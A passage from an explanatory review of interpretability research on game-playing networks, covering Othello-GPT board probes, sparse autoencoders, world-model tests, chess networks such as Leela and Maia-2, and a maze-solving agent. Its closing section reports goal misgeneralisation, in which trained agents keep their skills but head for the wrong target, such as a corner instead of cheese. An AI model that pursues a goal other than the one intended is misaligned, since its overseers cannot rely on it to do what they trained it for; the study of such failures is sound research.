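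They also tested individual patterns. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a diagonal, and zeroed the neurons that responded to it. They then compared positions where the move was legal because of that pattern with positions where it was legal because of another, such as a row. Over all 60 squares, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in the first group and 0.031 in the second. The contrast was clearer for large drops on squares away from the centre of the board, where the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases in the first group and 7.9% in the second.

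So the neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but the network also has other ways to find the same moves. Even after these removals, more than 99% of its top-ranked moves were legal.

### Rules as a way of building a board

The evidence suggests that the rules in the "bag of heuristics" are how the network builds a world model, rather than an alternative to one. The neuron for A4 changes the same variables for B4, C4 and D4 that the probes read. Flipping D5 by hand also makes the network predict the right new legal moves, even on boards that no game can reach. This would be hard to explain if the rules led straight from past moves to legal moves without a shared board in between.

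Singh and colleagues also found no second copy of the board. They trained probes on the activations after the sixth layer, and these classified 99.4% of squares correctly. They then erased the directions those probes used and trained new ones, which scored 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy in those activations, but not a nonlinear copy or one in another layer.

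A transformer's design also prevents it from replaying the game one complete board at a time, as a comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explains. When a layer processes a move, it can use what the layers below it computed for earlier moves, but not what later layers computed. If the board after move 20 is complete only after the sixth layer, the network can't use it until the seventh layer of its work on move 21, when the new board should already be finished. The network therefore has to work from partial information about earlier boards, and one way to do that is to use rules that are probably right.

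Another commenter points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If the checks happened all at once, as they do within a layer, an observer couldn't easily tell that they came from one short program. This is a good objection to treating local rules as proof that there is no algorithm, but it doesn't show that Othello-GPT has one. The A4 neuron doesn't apply its rule to other columns. The network's rules would amount to one algorithm written out many times if it had a matching neuron for every column and direction, but not if each part of the board had its own shortcuts.

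Unlike a correct program, a collection of approximate rules can fail on boards where too many of the rules are wrong at once. Lin and colleagues suggested that this could explain the network's rare predictions of illegal moves, but they had not yet examined those errors.

### Finding the board without labels

Because sparse autoencoders need no labels, they offer a test of whether single squares are the units that stand out in the activations.

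In an early attempt to find board features with a sparse autoencoder, researchers in 2024 trained their own Othello-GPT on 640,000 games and a 1,024-feature autoencoder on its activations. Linear probes could read 180 facts about whether a particular square was empty, "mine" or "yours" fairly well. Only 9 of the 180 had a matching feature in the autoencoder, and all 9 were about empty squares. Changing the autoencoder and using an earlier layer later raised the number to 33. This network was much weaker than the original Othello-GPT, with about 5% illegal predictions, so the low number of matches may partly reflect how poorly it represented the board.

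Karvonen and colleagues used the original network, and a similar one trained on chess, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. Both use the $F_1$ score, which combines a feature's precision (how often the fact is true when the feature is active) and its recall (how often the feature is active when the fact is true):

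$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

*Coverage* takes the $F_1$ score of the best single feature for each fact about the board and averages these scores. *Reconstruction* combines features. For each fact, it keeps every feature with a precision of at least 95%, predicts that the fact is true whenever any of those features is active, and compares the resulting board with the real one.

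Suppose one feature is active when D5 and D6 both hold black discs, and another when D5 holds a black disc and D6 doesn't. If the two situations are equally common, each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 for "D5 is black", which gives an $F_1$ of 0.67. At least one of them is active whenever D5 is black, so reconstruction is perfect for that square even though coverage isn't.

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
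|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The best autoencoders recovered most of the board, but usually not as one feature per square. This is consistent with a network that works with local combinations of discs. It may also result from the autoencoder's penalty on active features, which is lower when one feature represents a common group of discs than when several features represent single squares.

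*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) favours autoencoders over probes, arguing that they separate the network's features better. But probes score higher in the table at recovering the board. The autoencoders also needed labels, because Karvonen and colleagues used the true boards to decide what each feature meant.

### Two routes to the same board

If a network predicts legal moves from a coherent board, its predictions should depend only on where the discs are and who moves next. From the opening position, the sequences D6, C6, C5 and C5, C6, D6 lead to the same board. Black holds C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, white holds C6 and E4, and white's only legal moves are C4 and E6. A network that allows E6 after one sequence and rejects it after the other is not relying on the board alone.

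*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces two tests of a network's world model. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. The network allows a continuation, which can be many moves long, if it gives each move a probability above a small threshold.

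"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" argues that testing only whether a network's next move is legal can be badly misleading. In its example, two players drop discs into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A network that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full. This problem affects Othello less because its legal moves keep changing.

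The Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones as the networks played out games. The network trained on random games still produced almost perfectly legal games, but the one trained on championship games failed as soon as any moves were replaced.

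Experts seldom play legal but terrible moves, so it is reasonable for the championship network to give them a low probability. This can explain some failures of distinction but not failures of compression, because if two openings reach the same board, an expert's good moves are the same after both.

A network's predictions can be inconsistent even when a probe can read the state from its activations. Vafa and colleagues trained another network on random routes through Manhattan. A linear probe recovered the current intersection 99% of the time, and almost all the predicted turns were legal. But the network scored only 0.50 on the compression test, which checks whether it allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. A score of 1 would mean it always did.

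In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested what Othello networks carry over to new tasks. They trained networks further on small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the board, then looked at how the networks' answers extended to other boards. The networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves. For example, black's openings D6 and C5 produce different boards, but white can reply to either with C4, C6 or E6. A network that groups boards this way would tend to give both the same answer, even if the new task required different ones. The middle layers could still represent the board accurately, since the last layers have to turn that board into a list of legal moves. But even if a probe can find the board, the network won't necessarily rely on it when learning a new task.

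### Other networks and other rules

The championship and random training sets differ in size as well as in the kind of game, since the championship set has about 130,000 games and the random set has more than 20 million. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) varied the amount of data for seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With 20,000 games of each kind, GPT-2 made illegal predictions 17.7% of the time on championship games and 26.8% on random ones. With all the data, the figures were 5.6% and less than 0.1%. Random games are evidently not easier to learn from in small numbers, so the amount of data probably explains much of the advantage of the network trained on them.

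After training on the full set of random games, all seven models predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Pretraining on ordinary language usually didn't help and often made the results worse.

Yuan and Søgaard also fitted mappings between the models' activations and found similarities of 74% to 93% on random games when they paired the same positions. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes. That seems too generous, because the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, at which point 27% to 38% of their predictions on random games were illegal. Models can be similar because they have learned the same partial regularities rather than an accurate board.

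*MetaOthello* tests more directly what networks share by training single networks on two games at once. One variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Another, DelFlank, removes trapped discs and has a different rule for legal moves. A third, Iago, is ordinary Othello with scrambled names for the squares.

For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the probes' directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). For Othello and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Editing one game's boards with the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using the matching probe. For Othello and Iago, the similarity was 0.03, no better than chance, but a single rotation of all the directions raised it to 0.98. Fitting a rotation to shuffled directions gave 0.68, so fitting alone can account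 for much of the match, but not all.

This makes it easier to separate the board from the rules that update it. The network can use much the same variables for squares under different rules, but it still has to determine which rules apply. The same sequence of moves can be legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The researchers traced this step mainly to the fourth and fifth layers and pushed the activations there towards one game or the other. Before the edit, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the total probability given to moves legal in just one of the two games. That share rose to 0.68 when the researchers pushed towards ordinary Othello and fell to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip.

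However, the network doesn't always keep both boards. Long sequences that are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank almost never occur in random DelFlank games. On such sequences, probes in the fifth layer recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67.1%. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raised that to 77.4%. A board that probes recover well in common positions can therefore be inaccurate in rare ones, even when the moves fully determine it.

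### Illegal moves late in the game

The original Othello-GPT is also less reliable late in the game than its 0.01% error rate suggests. Li and colleagues, who measured that rate, counted an error only when the network's most likely move was illegal. Cao and colleagues instead added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves. This total generally grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58, so sampling moves from the network's probabilities at that point would produce an illegal move about once in 14 tries.

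Cao and colleagues divided illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap no discs, and those legal only for the other player. Linear probes trained on labelled examples of the activations accurately separated legal from illegal moves and could also tell the three kinds apart.

They then tried to detect violations without labels, from how far the activations move between one turn and the next. If $z_t$ is the vector of activations at move $t$, the step length is

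$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert .$$

The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in 2,000 legal games, then compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it. It gives a high score when the steps become unusually short. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using the features of one type of sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations raised this to about 75%.

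That is too weak to flag illegal moves reliably, and the detector also needs data from the three moves after the one it is classifying. Short steps and illegal moves are correlated, but this doesn't show that either causes the other. Cao and colleagues leave the causal test for later work. It would involve pushing the activations towards a particular kind of violation and checking whether the network then makes that illegal move.

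## Chess networks: pieces on the board and moves still to come

Looking ahead would not have helped Othello-GPT, but it can help chess networks because they usually learn from people's games or from a program's search for good moves. Some chess networks receive only the written record of a game and have to work out where the pieces are. Others receive the board as input, so finding the piece positions inside them would show very little, and researchers look for information about future moves instead.

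### Reading the board from move text

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed written chess games as a test of whether language models keep track of a changing situation. One advantage of chess is that a simple prompt can test whether a model is tracking the board. If the notation gives each move as a starting square and a landing square, a researcher can supply a starting square and check whether the model completes it with a square that the piece there can reach. This method tests only the model's output, so Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for the board in the activations.

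Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time and predict the next character. In chess, letters label the columns and numbers label the rows, so "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the sixth column and third row. The text doesn't include the knight's starting square. The 16-layer network still produced legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. In a random sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating memorised games.

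A linear probe classified each square using 13 labels, one for empty squares and one for each of the six kinds of piece on either side. As with Othello, Karvonen labelled pieces as mine or yours. The probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly after the sixth layer of the smaller network and 99.6% after the twelfth layer of the larger one. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, mainly because empty squares are common and easy to predict. The $F_1$ scores of these probes for individual kinds of piece ranged from 0.47 to 0.68, whereas probes on the trained networks scored at least 0.97 for every kind.

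To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. Suppose the network is about to move a white pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen subtracts the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations at several layers and leaves the text unchanged. The network then generates five moves, and Karvonen checks whether they are legal on a board without that pawn. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal over 5,000 positions.

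| | Real board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, piece deleted | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, piece deleted | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The improvement from 41.0% to 90.4% slightly overstates the evidence. Without the edit, most illegal moves are moves of the deleted piece, so a network could improve a lot just by not moving that piece. Comparing the two boards after the edit gives better evidence. The 8-layer network's moves are legal 90.4% of the time on the altered board but only 81.8% on the real one, so at least 8.6% of its moves are legal only if the piece is gone. One such move is a queen going from d3 to c2, where the deleted pawn still stands in the real game.

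The edit isn't fully selective. Afterward, the probes read the other pawns less clearly, and 8% to 10% of the moves are illegal even on the altered board. The result also depends on which layer is edited. Editing only the fifth layer of the smaller network gave 85.5% legal moves, but editing only the last gave 42.5%, hardly better than no edit. Edits to Othello-GPT's last layers failed in the same way.

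This affects how to read a more sceptical study, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, in which Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and tried to force them into illegal moves. Their strongest adversary plays white and always picks the legal move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. In ordinary games, the networks trained on the largest datasets produced legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. One network was trained on the same 16 million Lichess games as Karvonen's, and the adversary still forced it into an illegal move in just under 40% of games, and in 86% when each side began with 30 random moves.

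A second adversary picked the moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. This should have caused many illegal moves if the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads. But the Lichess network made an illegal move in only about 6% of games against this adversary, compared with 29% when the network chose white's moves as well. Even when the adversary succeeded, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards found by probes play no causal role in most of their networks.

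The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because their probes read the last layer, where the network may no longer be using the board. Karvonen's edits also fail at that layer. The forced errors are stronger evidence, because they show that a network can represent the board accurately and still choose an illegal move, especially in positions unlike those in its training games.

### Player skill as a variable

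Human games have properties that random ones lack, such as the players' skill. Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish games by players with Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on an untrained copy. Karvonen then averaged the activations over 2,000 games of each kind and added the difference between the two averages to the network's activations during play.

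From the normal starting position, adding the difference raised the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%. The gain was much larger after 20 random opening moves, from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with such openings as low-skill, so the network had probably been predicting bad players' moves even though it could play better.

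In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in Maia-2, a transformer that receives the board and a player's rating and predicts the move a person with that rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Since the board and the weights stay the same, only the rating can account for the change.

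One possibility is that a low rating removes information about the position, such as whether an enemy piece threatens the queen. To test this, Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes for 172 such facts. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly varied with the rating (the typical standard deviation was 0.57 percentage points). Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others.

They then froze every layer except the last, which turns 1,024 activations into a score for each move, and retrained a separate copy of that layer for each of 71 facts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Copies trained only on activations from the highest rating did nearly as well, at 80.0%. A weighted sum can't compute a complicated tactic by itself, so much of the information needed to find the best move must already be present at low ratings.

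A better output layer would not necessarily make the low-rated network play well overall. Jiao and colleagues tested each copy of the layer on positions in which the relevant fact mattered, so a copy could do well by always responding to one kind of threat. On positions involving other facts, the copies mostly did worse than the original layer. Amplifying sparse autoencoder features that correspond to the relevant fact provides stronger evidence and needs no retraining of Maia-2. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features, while probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Probe accuracy at a given rating is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the fact affects the move.

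The rating also changes which parts of a network matter. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, removed each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, Maia-2's successor, at ratings from 700 to 2500. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth of the influential heads increased by 0.88 of a layer as the rating rose. The depth also increased for blunders, even though their probability fell. Researchers therefore can't assume that the heads they identify as important at one rating matter equally at another.

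### From AlphaZero to Leela

The search for chess concepts inside networks began with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and used a network to guide Monte Carlo tree search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed every block of the network at many stages of training for concepts such as king safety. They could read many of these more accurately from the activations than from the input. Early in training, the network's evaluation of a position depended mostly on how many pieces each side had, and king safety became an important predictor only later. McGrath and colleagues stated that their probes measured correlation, not causation. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts absent from human games and used puzzles to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

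Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. They probed for nine patterns, including the bridge, in which two pieces can connect through either of two cells, so the opponent can't block both. As a control, they trained probes on boards with the cells shuffled in a fixed way, which keeps the information but destroys the patterns. They also built positions that the agent could win only by using a pattern correctly. During training, the agent passed these tests with tree search before its network could pass them alone, which suggests that the search found the patterns and the network then learned them from it. They didn't test whether disturbing the network's representation of a pattern changes its moves.

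Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, and the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Its network learned to predict the moves that a tree search would favour. The full program looks ahead by design because it runs a search, so *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network receives one position and outputs a probability for each legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers, so any information it uses about later moves must be in its activations. A program that plays this way, without search, has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

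Leela's design makes it much easier to guess where such information might be. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. It has a vector of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, rather than one for each word or move in a sequence. Attention heads copy information from one square's vector to another's. At the end, the network scores a move using only the vectors of the piece's starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store later moves in the vectors of the squares where those moves start and land.

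### One puzzle, move by move

In one of their puzzles, white has a single winning line:

1. White moves a knight to g6.
2. Black has only one reply, which is to capture the knight with a pawn.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

The knight is a sacrifice. Black's capture opens the h column, along which the rook then attacks the king. Counting only the pieces, the first move looks terrible, and it makes sense only because of the third. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is white's second.)

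To see what the network relies on, they made a second board that differs on h6. This square lies on the rook's line to the king, so a piece there would prevent the checkmate. They used activation patching to copy the vector for one square, at one layer, from the network's run on the altered board into its run on the real one. If the probability of the knight move then falls sharply, that vector contained something the network needed.

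In an early layer, the most important square is h6, which is unavoidable because the two inputs differ only there. In a late layer it is g6, where the knight lands, as expected, because the network uses that square's vector to score the move. More interestingly, the most important square in the middle layers is h4, an empty square where the rook lands two turns later.

### Testing thousands of puzzles

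Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using the large network and a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the small network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, or if the large one gave less than 50% to any of them. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, since otherwise there might be no particular third move to find. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

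They chose the altered boards in a similar way. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that reduced the large network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network, then picked the one that affected the small network least. Such a change should affect whatever lets the large network solve the puzzle, but not the results of cruder rules.

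They measured the effect of each patch in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the landing square of the third move at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. As a deliberately demanding baseline, they used the most influential of the 61 squares that remained in each puzzle after also excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. Patching that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

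The network then has to move information from the third move's square to the first move's. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head L12H12, in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In each chess position, a head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Each weight determines how much information flows from one square to the other. In the example puzzle, one of these weights controls the flow from h4 to g6.

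Setting only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, the effect of removing the single weight was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

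Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Some pass information only between squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads for the type of piece making that move and blocked all information they carried from its landing square, except to the square the piece came from. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, had little effect.

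Finally, they trained a probe to find where the third move lands. Its form copies the way an attention head compares two squares. If the first move lands on square $t$, the probe gives square $y$ the probability

$$\Pr(y \mid t) = \frac{\exp\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_t\right)}{\sum_z \exp\left(h_z^{\top} U^{\top} V h_t\right)},$$

where $h_y$ is the vector for square $y$, the sum runs over all 64 squares, and $U$ and $V$ are matrices learned from 70% of the puzzles. On the remaining puzzles, its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained network, so it can't be solving the puzzles itself.

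The effects vary widely between kinds of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, as on g6. Before selection, the share was 47%. When the two moves land on different squares, most of the effects are much weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the rest of that head. The evidence is therefore strongest for sacrifices and similar exchanges.

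### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by the squares their moves land on, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on another. If all three moves land on different squares, it is a 123 puzzle.

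L12H12 mattered mainly in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate. In 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz also found that L12H12 responds to the same pattern further into the future. In an 11223 puzzle, for example, the third and fourth moves land on the same square and the fifth lands elsewhere, and patching the fifth move's square clearly affected the choice of the first move. The effect almost vanished in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy was low but better than on an untrained network.

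The opponent's moves, the second and fourth, are an odd exception. Probes could find information about these moves, but when one had a landing square that no other move shared, patching that square never had much direct effect. Jenner and colleagues had noticed the same thing about the second move and suggested that the opponent's reply may be too obvious to need much representation.

Cruz also examined 609 positions with two good first moves, A and B, that led to different third moves and to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square where B's third move lands often made Leela more likely to choose A, and patching the square for A's third move often made it more likely to choose B. One would expect this if the value of each first move depended on its own continuation. L12H12 also carried information separately for the two lines.

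### Correct lines that the final layers discard

A network can contain a winning continuation and still choose another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested what the same Leela network would play if it stopped early, by removing the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and letting the output layers pick a move from what remained. When these shortened networks played one another, their ratings rose steadily with depth, from about 600 after the first layer to 2268 for the full network. But the full network failed some puzzles that a shortened network solved.

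Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the full network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one that neither captures nor gives check. Almost half of the correct lines end in checkmate.

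When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles, the results resembled those for solved puzzles, which suggests that look-ahead still works in these positions and that the earlier layer doesn't find the right move by luck. The third move's landing square was unusually important in the middle layers, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The team also tested forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they cut the one link in L12H12, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles.

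The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong when the winning move is a sacrifice. To test this, they used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate a change in the activations that would make the network choose moves that do less to reduce the opponent's threats. Adding this change near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

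The edit shows that a preference for safety helps keep the network from playing these solutions, but it may do more than recover solutions the network had already found. The edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles are often aggressive, so a network pushed towards aggression will find some of them even if it has not looked ahead.

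The training objective doesn't cause this forgetting. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, and it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play that move. The full engine also finds it if it searches long enough.

### Sparse features in a stronger network

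The experiments on Leela so far all began with a guess about which squares would matter. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead broke down a newer and stronger Leela network, BT4, into sparse features. They trained one set of sparse components to imitate the parts of each layer that process each square separately, and another to imitate the attention heads. These components resemble the sparse autoencoders used on Othello-GPT, but they also approximate the calculations between one layer and the next.

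Each feature is active on particular squares, so a program can check its meaning against the board. One feature marks the squares that the player's bishop can reach, with a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 85.8%. The meanings of tactical features are less certain. Lin and colleagues interpret one as marking squares where a queen or rook can give checkmate. They tested it against the weaker condition that the piece can give check there, and its precision was only 64.5%. In *Chessformer* (2026), which introduces the architecture behind Maia-3, many sparse features are also most active on the squares involved in a tactic.

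To trace a move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn, record how much the move's probability changes, and measure how the important features affect one another. In one position, white's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7. BT4 assigns this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. In the trace, the attention layers carry information to h7 about white's bishop on d3, which supports the queen. The trace also includes features for the squares that black's rook on f7 defends. Lin and colleagues attribute the mistake to features that give too much weight to the defensive role of white's pawn on g2.

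This looks like the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found, although it is a detailed account of one position, not a measurement across many. The account concerns an immediate checkmate, so it can't show how the network represents a later move. The traces for different candidate moves run largely in parallel, and their features gradually concentrate on the squares where each move starts and ends. That explains how a single pass can evaluate several moves at once, but a search would also have to compare what follows from them.

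### Search or pattern matching?

On one reading, the network represents a rook arriving on h4, computes that this gives checkmate, and passes the result back to g6, where it supports the knight sacrifice. The experiments fit this account well, because the crucial square is empty at the start, the rook heads matter when the later move is a rook move, and the information travels towards the square of the move being considered. Cruz's results with two good lines also fit, since disrupting one continuation makes the other first move more likely.

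On the other reading, the network recognises a familiar pattern in the present position. Before anyone moves, it is already true that a knight can reach g6, a pawn must capture it, and a rook can reach h4. A network that had learned this pattern from thousands of similar positions would also need to check h4, so patching that square or cutting its link to g6 would do the same damage. This reading explains the differences between puzzle types more naturally, since a general method of looking ahead shouldn't depend so much on whether two moves share a square. It also makes the weak effect of the opponent's landing squares less surprising. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

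The selection of puzzles also doesn't show whether the larger network looks ahead or relies on patterns. A network with 390,000 parameters may fail on a puzzle because it can't look ahead, or because it has room for far fewer patterns than one with 109 million. Litman's measurements on Maia-3 are weak evidence for patterns. As the rating rose, the extra shift towards deeper layers was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves. If higher ratings made the network calculate further ahead one layer after another, we might expect a larger shift for longer checkmates. But Litman measured how the depth changes with the rating, not how many steps the network calculates, and Maia-3 learned to imitate people.

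The two readings partly overlap, because a chain of learned patterns that takes a later move into account is already a limited kind of look-ahead. The evidence supports this limited look-ahead in Leela, since a particular later move can be read from the activations and information on that move's landing square affects the first move. This would count as search only if the network also generated different continuations and compared their outcomes. Cruz's experiment with two lines is the best evidence that it does, but two patterns competing for the same output could produce a similar result.

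Researchers have therefore located the future move in the network, but nobody has shown that it can be edited. Patching replaces a square's activations with those from a spoiled position, and cutting a link removes information. Neither sets the third move to a chosen alternative. A more decisive experiment would make the activations represent a different third move, leave the board as it is, and check whether the network switches to the first move that prepares it. Researchers have come closer to this with the box-pushing plans of a Sokoban agent.

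## A maze-solving agent: moving the goal inside the network

Researchers have sent a maze-solving agent to a different place by changing one number inside its network, though nobody has yet made Leela's activations represent a different future move. The agent is a mouse looking for cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied how it represents the cheese.

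The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and sees the whole maze from above as a 64-by-64-pixel picture. At each step its network, which has 3.5 million parameters, assigns a probability to each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). It has no memory, so each action depends only on the current picture. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to a reward more likely, and it was rewarded only for reaching the cheese.

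### The cheese or the corner

During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze, so heading for the top-right corner worked about as well as heading for the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The maze-solving agent can still find its way through a maze it has never seen, but it sometimes goes to the wrong place.

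More varied training makes the problem less common. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player jumps over hazards to reach a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level usually ignored coins placed elsewhere and ran to the end. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced these failures.

A single network can also contain two different wrong goals. The CoinRun network outputs both an action and an estimate of future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, but when they made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. So finding what raises the estimate would not have shown what guides the agent's moves.

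Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 maze agents to seek objects of various shapes and colours, then trained many of the agents on a second goal. Features of the first goal often kept attracting an agent after it had learned the second. Brown and Young can predict much of this from the training history using a few variables, but these variables are part of a model of the agents' behaviour, not of their activations.

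Mini and colleagues also began by studying the agent's behaviour. They collected 5,239 mazes with a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the decision square or to the corner.

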